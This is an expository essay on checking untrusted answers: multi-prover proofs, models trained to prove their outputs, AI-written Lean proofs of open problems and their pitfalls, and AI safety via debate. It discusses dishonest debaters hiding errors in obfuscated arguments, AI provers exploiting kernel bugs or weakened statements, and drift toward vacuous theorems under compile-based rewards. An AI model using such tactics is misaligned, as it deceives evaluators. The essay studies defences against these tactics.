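Programs can solve every problem in PSPACE, so an interactive proof with a single prover can't cover the halting problem. Adding a second prover helps if the two can't communicate, because the evaluator can then compare their answers, as a detective does with two suspects in separate rooms. Lin (2025) recounts in *MIPco=coRE* that this lets the evaluator check problems whose yes-answers have exponentially long certificates. Programs can still solve all of these problems, given enough time.

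In quantum physics, measurements on two entangled particles can agree more often than any plan made in advance would allow, even if the particles are far apart. Entanglement can't carry messages, but it lets the provers coordinate their answers. Although this can make cheating easier, Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020) proved in *MIP\*=RE* that, surprisingly, it also lets honest provers demonstrate far more.

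MIP* is the class of problems that an evaluator can check with several entangled provers, and RE is the class whose yes-answers a program can confirm in a finite time, such as "this program halts". Ji and colleagues showed how to efficiently turn any program into a game in which the evaluator sends each prover one question and applies a quick test to the two replies. If the program halts, the provers can win with a probability as close to 1 as they like. If it never halts, they can't win more than half the time. By playing repeatedly, the evaluator can make the chance of error as small as she wants. Her work depends on the length of the program, not on how long it runs. *Nonlocal Games Through Communication Complexity and Quantum Cryptography* (2025) describes this as an experiment with a time limit that could certify that a program halts, however long the program runs.

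This is compatible with the earlier result that no computable function limits how long a proof of halting may have to be. With such a limit, an evaluator could find out whether a program halts by searching through all the possible proofs. Searching through every possible exchange with the two provers would not tell her, because an exchange can end in acceptance even when the program never halts. The evidence for halting is how often the provers succeed when neither knows the other's questions.

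She could instead search through the provers' possible strategies, but she would need to know how much entanglement to allow. No computable function limits this amount either, because if one did, she could try every strategy within the limit and solve the halting problem. The exchange stays short, but in the construction by Ji and colleagues, the entanglement the provers need grows with the program's running time. Confirming that the six-state Busy Beaver champion halts would therefore take an impractically large amount.

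No protocol of this kind covers all the programs that never halt. If one did, a computer could search through strategies with more and more entanglement until it found one that won more than half the time. For any program that never halts, this search would confirm that fact in finite time, and so solve the halting problem.

Lin showed that the situation reverses under a more general mathematical model of entanglement. In this model both provers measure a single shared system, and the only requirement is that the order of their measurements makes no difference. A protocol then exists for programs that never halt, but no protocol covers all programs that do. Some of these games can't be won with any finite amount of entanglement. An experiment could in theory show whether nature allows more than the usual model does, but the known game for this is impractical because it has around 10²⁰ possible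 questions and answers.

In either case, the evaluator has to trust that the provers can't exchange messages during the game and that no physical effect coordinates their answers more strongly than the model allows.

### Models trained to prove their answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) applies interactive proofs to machine learning, because a model's average score doesn't show whether a particular answer is right. It proposes training models to give an answer and then prove that it is correct to a fixed verifier, a short program that people have written and proved sound.

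They tested this on greatest common divisors, with pairs of numbers up to 10,000. The proof is a pair of whole numbers called Bézout coefficients. For 84 and 30, the greatest common divisor is 6, and the coefficients −1 and 3 prove it, since −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The verifier checks this equation and checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 also divides the left side of the equation, so none can be greater than 6. The answer 3 also divides both numbers, but no coefficients can prove it, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6. This verifier never accepts a wrong answer. It asks no questions, so the proof is an ordinary certificate.

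Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, in several ways. In Transcript Learning, the model learns to imitate transcripts that contain a correct answer followed by a proof the verifier accepts. In Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, the model produces its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces those the verifier accepts. This method needs no example proofs, but it works only if the model already produces some accepted proofs, so they started with a model trained on transcripts. In a third version, the transcripts also include intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find the coefficients. They tested the models on 1,000 new pairs.

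| Training | Correct | Correct and proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model trained only on answers is the most accurate, with 2 wrong answers in 1,000, but a user can't tell which ones are wrong. The model trained on plain transcripts makes about 12 mistakes in 1,000. The verifier rejects all of them, along with about 385 correct answers that come without a valid proof, so a rejected answer is still about 97% likely to be right. When the transcripts include intermediate steps, the verifier rejects only about 40 answers in 1,000, of which roughly 14 are wrong.

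Soundness covers every input and every model, so the verifier rejects wrong answers even from a model designed to deceive it. The 96% success rate is only an average over pairs drawn in the same way as the training data, so the model might prove far fewer answers on unfamiliar inputs.

The models did more than copy Euclid's algorithm. Those trained with only the first few intermediate steps also proved answers for some pairs of numbers that needed more steps than the training examples showed. However, training with verifier feedback took four million rounds, compared with 100,000 for training on transcripts.

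Finding greatest common divisors doesn't require a neural network, since Euclid's algorithm does it almost instantly. The experiment shows that a model can learn to supply proofs, but each new task needs its own verifier and, so far, its own model. Training also needs proofs to imitate, which may be hard to find. One option is to generate the proof before the question. For example, some proofs that a number p is prime use the prime factors of p − 1, which are hard to find for a large p. It is easier to multiply some primes together, add 1, and keep the result if it is prime. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on such examples may learn how they were constructed instead of learning to reason.

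They regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now widely used to train language models, as an implementation of their feedback method. In practice, the reward often comes from comparing a final answer with an answer key. This can improve a model's average accuracy, but users get no certificate of correctness for a new answer unless a sound check also runs on it.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies training the verifier as well, instead of writing it by hand. This could extend the approach to tasks for which nobody can write a verifier, but the evaluator loses the mathematical proof of soundness. The paper also mentions a "proof of inference", which certifies that an output came from a particular model. This protects a customer against a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but the output can still be wrong.

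A verifier that learns to judge reasoning will accept some faulty arguments and reject some correct ones. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) calculates how many correct arguments such a verifier must reject to accept fewer faulty ones. The trade-off depends on the class of verifiers the learner can choose from. In some cases, the verifier can accept fewer faulty arguments without rejecting more correct ones, but in others, once the number of faulty arguments accepted falls below a critical level, the number of correct arguments rejected has no limit. The paper also proves that learning from feedback can take far fewer examples than imitating a perfect verifier's past judgments.

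Human evaluators also don't follow a protocol exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person who may make mistakes when questioning a language model about an answer. Earlier work by Zhang and Sedoc had assumed an ideal verifier and independent rounds. If rounds are independent and a false claim has an even chance of passing each one, 20 rounds reduce the risk of accepting it to about one in a million. But if one person in a hundred misunderstands the question and would accept the false claim in every round, more rounds can't bring the risk below 1%.

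## Theorems proved by AI and checked by Lean

Amit and colleagues needed a separate verifier for each task, whereas Lean, a proof checker similar to Coq, can check a proof of any statement written in its language. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems began producing Lean proofs of famous open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, produced by an unreleased model. One of the papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in complexity theory since Subhash Khot proposed it in 2002.

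### The conjecture

A unique game is a list of constraints on variables that each take one of k values. Each constraint links two variables, and for any value of one, exactly one value of the other satisfies the constraint. Suppose the values are 0, 1 and 2, with arithmetic modulo 3, and the constraints are y = x + 1, z = y + 1 and z = x. If x is 0, the first two constraints make y equal to 1 and z equal to 2, but the third requires z to be 0. Setting x to 1 or 2 leads to the same conflict, so no assignment satisfies all three constraints, though many satisfy two.

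An algorithm can easily determine whether some assignment satisfies every constraint, even with a million variables. It picks a variable, tries each of its k values, and follows the constraints from one variable to the next until they conflict or run out. If the constraints fall into unconnected groups, it does this for each group. But the method fails if even 1% of the constraints may remain unsatisfied, because a conflict then no longer rules out the value being tried.

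According to the conjecture, no other method does much better. For any ε and δ between 0 and ½, there is some k such that, when each variable can take k values, it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints from systems in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction δ. If ε and δ are both 0.01, the task is to distinguish systems in which at least 99% of the constraints can be satisfied together from those in which at most 1% can. "NP-hard" means that a polynomial-time method for this task would yield one for every problem in NP.

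According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's guide to the release, the theorem provides a polynomial-time procedure that turns any formula of a standard type, called 3SAT, into a unique game. If some assignment makes the formula true, the game is of the 99% kind, and otherwise it is of the 1% kind. Anyone who could quickly tell the two kinds apart could therefore quickly solve 3SAT, and with it every problem in NP.

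The result matters because it implies limits on algorithms for other problems. One is Max-Cut, which asks how to divide the points of a graph into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between them. An algorithm by Michel Goemans and David Williamson always gets at least about 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better percentage unless P = NP. OpenAI's model also proved this in a separate paper, without using unique games.

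### Who examined the proof

On 11 September, Dor Minzer, an MIT expert on the Unique Games Conjecture, began receiving messages about a rumored AI proof. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists then rushed to publish a milestone result of their own.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. The company had consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to publish the results. The group's members include the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. OpenAI released Lean versions of many of the proofs and promised more.

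The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced nothing publishable on more than nine in ten. This poor track record doesn't matter for a result with a sound Lean proof, but it is a reason for caution about the others, and OpenAI warned in the release that some of the unformalized results "could have issues". A day later it withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean version, because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had also counted 14 papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for new mathematics.

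The Unique Games proof did have a Lean version. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, cited it the day after the release when he wrote that he was "pretty sure" the result was a proof. He added that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward the conjecture for years, read the paper the first night and found it "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help".

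Moshkovitz might well have sent the paper back if she had been refereeing it for a journal. She could not follow why the earlier results it freely cites would help prove the theorem. But Lean had checked a formal version of the argument, so accepting the theorem did not depend on having a readable paper.

### What Lean checks

A Lean theorem consists of a formal statement and a proof. Here is a very small one:

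```
theorem swap_and (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

Everything before := is the statement. It means that for any propositions p and q, if h is a proof of "p and q", then "q and p" holds. The second line is the proof term, an expression that builds a proof of "q and p" from the parts of h.

Lean treats each proposition as a type and each proof of it as an object of that type. To check a proof, it only has to work out the type of an expression, much as an ordinary programming language makes sure that nobody adds a number to a name. In this case it takes four steps:

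1. h has type p ∧ q, so its second part, h.2, has type q.
2. Its first part, h.1, has type p.
3. A pair made of a proof of q and a proof of p has type q ∧ p.
4. This matches the type in the statement, so Lean accepts the proof.

If the second line were ⟨h.1, h.2⟩, the pair would have type p ∧ q, and Lean would reject it.

People and AI systems rarely write long proof terms by hand. They use commands called tactics, which search for a proof and construct the term automatically. The kernel, the small part of Lean that applies the rules of its logic, then checks every term. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes it as the component that all proofs have to get past. If the finished term passes, it doesn't matter whether the tactic had bugs or the AI system had unknown motives.

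A proof can also rely on axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. The command "#print axioms" lists them. The list is empty for swap_and, but most modern mathematics in Lean uses up to three standard axioms. One of them, Classical.choice, lets a proof pick an object of a given kind whenever one exists, without a rule for finding it. An AI system could make its work trivial by adding the Unique Games Conjecture itself as an axiom, and the kernel would accept it. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands for a missing proof. The list would show both the added axiom and any use of "sorry". This list is close to what Turing wanted from his ordinal logics, a short label for what a reader has to accept to accept a proof.

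Evaluators can automate this part of the inspection with Comparator, a tool listed in Reservoir, Lean's package index. It checks that a submitted proof uses only permitted axioms and that the kernel accepts it, and it can also run a second kernel.

### Bugs in the kernel

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. Lean accepted it because the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, reports that the developers pushed a fix one hour after somebody reduced the problem to a short proof of a contradiction.

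Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda, an independently written kernel. Supporters of Lean's design argue that a stored proof term is a certificate anyone can recheck with other software. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson used Kumar's proof to criticize this argument in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026). He wrote that he knew of no case in which a separate checker had caught an error that a kernel missed, and he compared stored proofs to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere and that then fails to start.

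De Moura points out that nanoda failed because of a different bug. Its developer had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so getting an invalid proof past both kernels took two separate bugs and an outdated copy of nanoda. This is a fair defense of using several kernels, though two of them can still fail on the same proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report.

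An evaluator who distrusts the source of a proof has to worry that the source will look for such bugs on purpose. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try this unasked. But AI models had become good at finding bugs, so he concluded that the proof checkers themselves needed proofs. Under his supervision, Claude wrote a new kernel called con-leche and a proof that it is consistent. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), everything con-leche accepts is true in a certain model within set theory, so it can never accept a contradiction.

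The proof assumes that the set theory is consistent, and Gödel's theorem makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable. The reasoning is also circular, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche. An error in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still let a false theorem through. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a different programming language, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both compilers in the same way to let a false theorem through. Claude wrote the checker, but none of this requires trusting Claude.

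In November 2026 Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, and mathematicians rushed to check it with the new kernel, con-leche.

The check can also be hard to run. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes what happened when Anthropic asked its author to look at the company's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He received 13 million lines of code, and his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for anything until he could compile it, which he eventually did after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

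### Proving the wrong statement

No kernel can determine whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians spent more than two and a half centuries on it without finding a proof. The following version has a one-line proof, which uses a fact from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics:

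```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) (e : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, (p.Prime ∧ q.Prime) → p + q = n :=
  ⟨0, 0, fun hp => absurd hp.1 Nat.not_prime_zero⟩
```

The mistake is the arrow, which means "if … then" and should be the sign for "and". As written, the theorem only requires two numbers p and q such that, *if* they are both prime, they add up to n. The proof uses 0 for both. Since 0 is not prime, the condition fails and the claim counts as true. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, and the list of axioms would not reveal the mistake.

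The same thing could happen with the Unique Games Conjecture. If a formal version left out the requirement that the procedure run in polynomial time, it would be easy to prove. The procedure could try every assignment for the 3SAT formula, however long that took, and output one of two fixed games. If the formula is satisfiable, it outputs a game with the single constraint y = x, which is easy to satisfy. If not, it outputs a game with 100 values and the 100 constraints y = x, y = x + 1, and so on up to y = x + 99, modulo 100. Any choice of x and y satisfies exactly one of these, or 1%. The theorem would look much like the conjecture but have no consequences for Max-Cut or anything else.

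Mistakes that make a statement too strong tend to surface when somebody tries to prove it. For example, Xena Project gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which a, b and c can be any natural numbers. In Lean these include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and no proof of it will compile. Mistakes that make a statement too weak also make it easier to prove, so trying to prove it tends not to reveal them. An AI system rewarded in training for proofs that compile could drift toward such mistakes without intending to deceive.

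How much an evaluator has to read depends on the subject. OpenAI's model also proved that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, never have a real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for error.

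The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof in 2026. According to the Xena Project blog, the statement relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those of the sporadic groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A proof does rule out many possible errors. If one sporadic group were defined wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But a proof would not reveal a definition so loose that every group fitted it, because the theorem would then be trivially true.

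For some results, experts read the definitions line by line. OpenAI's model proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical basis of particle physics, exists. A committee of five physicists and mathematicians led by David Gross then oversaw the checking of the result. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the committee didn't need to recheck the logic and concentrated on whether the Lean definitions and problem statements match the standard ones.

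### How often the statement and the claim differ

Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of OpenAI's results, but as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena Project reported that people still hadn't done the necessary tests for many of the papers, though its author had no reason to expect failures.

He did find that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or about 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees Lean code next to a paper may assume that the code proves the paper's main theorem.

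In response to the post, the website Artificial Wasteland audited its own Lean-checked results. Its audit report, *The Footprint Moved*, describes four tests of each of the 26 files: whether the file's statement matches the claim on the page, whether it compiles, whether it uses only the listed axioms, and whether a second kernel agrees. Six kernels accepted all 26 files. But two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, eight theorems now relied on an axiom that the pages didn't list, and 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. Most of the errors were in the English descriptions, which kernels don't check.

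Neither count is a general error rate for machine translation, because OpenAI deliberately published partial formalizations and Artificial Wasteland is a small site. Google DeepMind gives no error rate for *Formal Papers*, its collection of AI-translated papers, but states in a notice that the match between informal and formal statements is experimental and requires human verification. The fraction of files that compile can't substitute for an error rate, because a compiler accepts unfaithful translations as readily as faithful ones.

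In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish two tasks that people often confuse. In the first, somebody has already translated a theorem correctly into Lean, and an AI system only has to find a proof that compiles, using the written proof as a guide. In the second, the system has to translate the whole text faithfully, including every step of the argument. An AI system can succeed at the first task by quietly replacing a faulty step with a correct one. The theorem is then certain, but the written proof may still be wrong. Their main example is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They show that its Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

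This mismatch is harmless for an evaluator who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, provided the formal statement is right. But a mathematician who takes an intermediate result from the paper and uses it elsewhere may be relying on something Lean never checked.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, so no single method can translate every text correctly. As with halting, people can still settle particular cases, and a sentence such as "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes" is easy to translate.

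An evaluator who doubts a formal statement can ask a second AI system to translate the same claim into Lean. She can then try to prove in Lean that the two statements are equivalent, and the attempt will probably fail if one leaves something out. This helps only if the two systems wrote their definitions independently. If both copied the same faulty definition, the statements will be equivalent but wrong.

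### Certainty without understanding

Many mathematicians want to learn from a proof why a theorem is true, not just that it is, and to find techniques they can use on other problems. The Unique Games paper was a poor substitute for a human proof in both respects when it appeared. Moshkovitz described its central construction as "alien craziness". Proofs of this type replace each variable with a long table that encodes its value, then test the table at random places. Researchers had studied two such codes for years, but the model used neither. Moshkovitz still thought there might be a proof with a more natural code.

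The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) found mathematicians divided between excitement and alarm, with some worried about peer review and the value of graduate study. If AI produces proofs faster than anyone can understand them, the field may accumulate theorems that nobody can explain or build on.

The usual reply is that certification and explanation serve different purposes, and that people often need only one of them. A programmer deciding whether to keep searching for a better Max-Cut algorithm needs to know that the theorem is true, but she doesn't need to understand the code with the noise test. A beautiful explanation, meanwhile, is of little use if the theorem is false. Having the certificate first may even help with the explanation, because people can spend months on a difficult paper knowing that they aren't studying a mistake.

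There are early signs that explanations can follow such proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognized a trick of his own in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated OpenAI problems. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run average behavior. The paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. When Moshkovitz couldn't work out the purpose of one component of the Unique Games proof, she asked OpenAI's Astra model, which gave her reasonable claims assembled from across the paper. An AI system can explain a proof wrongly, but a reader can formalize the doubtful step and check it with Lean. OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results.

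An evaluator who relies on Lean to check a proof must still understand the statement being proved. For the zeta function, that requires reading nine lines and having a mathematics degree. For the classification of finite simple groups, it requires reading thousands of lines of definitions, and only the specialists whose understanding machine checking was meant to make optional are qualified to judge them.

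### Questions that Lean can't take

Lean can check the Unique Games proof because every term in the conjecture has an exact definition, including "constraint", "fraction" and "polynomial time". An exactly defined question may still have no proof or disproof in Lean, because Lean's axioms, like those of set theory, don't settle whether certain programs halt.

Lean can't check answers to most questions, because nobody can write the questions down formally. For example, Lean can certify what follows from the Navier–Stokes equations, but experiments have to determine whether the equations describe water well enough for some purpose. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, while real water consists of molecules. Similarly, engineers can prove that software meets a specification, but somebody has to write the right specification.

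Lean could check any theorems in a research strategy, but it could not check the claim that the strategy is good, or many ordinary judgments about mathematics itself. For example, Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI's release appears to settle 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. AI systems produced that ranking, and Lean cannot check it because "important" has no formal definition.

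## Two AI systems argue before a weaker judge

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to check answers to questions too informal to check in Lean. Two AI systems argue about the answer, and a person who could not have found it judges which system won.

Both systems see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. If this works, each system learns to give answers it can defend and to find flaws in its opponent's answers.

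Irving and colleagues describe a person who asks where to go on vacation. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first says her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. She never sees a full list of considerations, because each system raises only the point it expects to win with. The debate follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments. It favors the truth only if it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds as a question for experiments.

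### Down to one number

Their clearest example is about counting primes. Suppose a judge can add and test whether a single number is prime, but has no time to count the primes in a long range. One system, the proposer, states a total, then must split the range in half and give a count for each half. The other system, the critic, chooses which half to dispute, and the process repeats on that half.

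There are 18 primes below 64. If the proposer claims 19, the debate could go like this:

| Range | True count | Proposer's count | Proposer's split | Critic disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 18 | 19 | 11 + 8 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 7 | 8 | 4 + 4 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 3 | 4 | 1 + 3 | 56–63 |
| 56–63 | 2 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 60–63 |
| 60–63 | 1 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 62–63 |
| 62–63 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 63 |

The proposer now has to defend the claim that 63 is prime. The judge notices that 63 = 7 × 9, and the proposer loses. If a total is wrong, the count for at least one of its halves must also be wrong, so at every step the critic can choose a half that contains an error. The fastest algorithm that Irving and colleagues knew of would take about 2⁵⁰ steps, or a million billion, to count the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, but a debate about the total would take only 100.

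In the sum-check protocol, the evaluator exposes a false sum with her own random numbers, but random choices would be almost useless here. If the judge picked the halves by tossing a coin, she would reach 63 only once in 64 debates, and every other number would check out. She needs a critic that can find the error and tries to win. A critic that chose the wrong half even once could let the false total pass. Debate removes the need to trust the proposer, but the judge still relies on the critic's skill, so a won debate doesn't strictly certify an answer.

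### What optimal play could achieve

Irving and colleagues analyze which problems debate can solve by modeling the judge as a polynomial-time test H. If H answers a question q alone, it can handle only problems in P. With one statement x from the proposer as a certificate, it can handle NP. If the critic may reply with y, the proposer wins when there is an x such that H(q, x, y) is true for every possible y. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play with a suitable H gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE.

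An interactive proof with a single prover also covers PSPACE, but it relies on the sum-check protocol, which requires the question to be written as a polynomial. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the equality of IP and PSPACE can fail when a computation uses a black box. Human judgment is such a black box, since nobody can write it down as a formula. Debate can still use it, because the judge only has to judge the disputed step.

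The judge also needs to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a computation made of simple operations that each combine two bits. The proposer writes down the result of every operation, and the critic names one result that is wrong. The judge reads which operation produced it, that operation's two inputs and the result. For a computation with 2²⁰ operations, about a million, this is 23 bits. They prove that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

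These theorems assume that both systems play optimally, however much computing power that takes, and that the judge is right about the last step. She also needs a way to check that step. As Irving and colleagues put it, two systems can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin.

### Errors that neither side can find

The assumption about computing power turned out to be the weak one. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes experiments from around 2020 in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. The researchers found remedies for several dishonest tactics. For example, to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous statements, they let the opponent ask a saved copy of the debater clarifying questions. The copy didn't know how the debate had continued. But they found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments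 that both debaters know are wrong somewhere, although neither knows where.

They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a much larger relative of RSA-260. An honest debater runs a fast test that shows the number is composite without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but a debater who could always tell which one would be able to factor RSA-2048. The honest debater therefore has to guess which claim is false. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen range again, and the debate almost certainly ends at a true claim.

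The dishonest debater can also say that the honest argument contains a hard-to-find error. The judge then has two long arguments, and every step she checks in either one is correct. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool anyone, since a judge can learn that factoring is hard and that the proof of the primality test is not. However, they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, and they found nothing to distinguish those arguments from honest ones.

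The debate about primes has the same weakness. The critic has to know the true counts to choose the right half, but no known algorithm could compute them in a reasonable time for numbers of several hundred digits.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if both debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only arguments that are short enough to search for errors or that remain valid despite a few errors. Random checks don't help much with other arguments. If an argument has a million steps and one error, checking a thousand steps at random would find the error once in a thousand attempts. Many well-founded beliefs have no argument of either trustworthy kind. For example, an expert may be rightly 90% confident because of long experience, but unable to write out reasons that a layperson could check step by step.

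### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate, which avoids the problem by making the proposer write out its entire argument before the critic responds. Suppose a person could confirm an answer by working through T steps, some of which require her judgment. The proposer writes down all T steps, the critic names one that it disputes, and the judge checks only that one. The honest side can always win using only slightly more computation than T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments needed does not grow with T.

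The paper's theorems model human judgment as a Turing oracle. Since people don't always agree, the paper also covers the case where the oracle gives each answer with some probability. In one example, a review of studies on caffeine and learning, the proposer excludes a study and predicts that three-quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the critic objects, the judge polls raters, and the proposer wins if the result is close enough to three-quarters.

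This version needs another condition, because many small errors in such predictions could add up to a wrong conclusion. For some number K, changing every probability by at most ε must change the chance of the final result by less than Kε. The correct side then wins at least three times in five, and repetition can raise that rate. The number of ratings grows with K² rather than with T. The published protocol still requires 192 × (150K)² × log 100 ratings of the disputed step, or about 20 million when K is 1, although proofs of this kind aren't meant to keep such numbers small.

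This theorem has been formalized in Lean with somewhat different constants, but the formalization can't establish that real debaters and judges meet the theorem's conditions. The debaters must be able to predict accurately how people would judge any step, and the theorem treats human judgment as correct by definition. Whether something similar holds when people make systematic mistakes is an open question.

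The proposer must also be able to write the argument out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's own reasoning may be quite short, while a version that people could judge step by step would be far too long to produce. The debaters could then explore only a small part of the long version, which brings back the problem of hidden errors.

### Betting on where the error is

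In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) change the critic's task. The proposer, now called the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The critic, now called the estimator, assigns a probability to each subclaim instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In the last round, human judgment settles the bet.

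Suppose the prover makes ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover could gain only if it knew something about a particular subclaim that the estimator didn't, so it no longer benefits from hiding an error where neither side can find it.

But the estimator could also reject a sound argument by casting a little doubt on every step. The paper therefore requires the sound argument to be stable, which means that if each subclaim is wrong with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε, for some number ρ. Suppose two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 no matter how many studies there are. If a conclusion needs every one of 100 subclaims to be true, as in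 a mathematical proof, ρ is 100 and the argument is less stable. The paper suggests that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and keep this kind of debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The main theorem has two parts, for a debate with d levels of subclaims:

- **Completeness.** Suppose the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable, with each condition failing on at most a fraction γ of questions. Then on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions, an honest prover can expect to earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does.
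- **Soundness.** For every prover, some estimator keeps the prover's average earnings to at most P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. Here P is the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly, and η can be as small as one likes. This holds even if the arguments are unstable and nobody can settle the subclaims.

A true claim with no stable argument therefore tends to lose, so the method gives up some completeness to remain sound. An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the paper's current authors found and fixed the error.

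The estimator's computation grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. The computation also grows with 1/η². If ρ is 4 and d is 5, an honest prover is only sure of earning 1/4,096, so η has to be smaller than that, which multiplies the computation by at least another 16 million. The proof builds the estimator using the true answers at every step. This shows that a good estimator exists, but nobody has proved that training would find one.

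The guarantee also covers only average accuracy. If training reaches the right equilibrium and the conditions hold on nearly all questions, the prover answers all but a small fraction correctly. The judge still can't always tell which debater is right, so she can't be sure that a particular answer is correct.

### Judges who have not read the text

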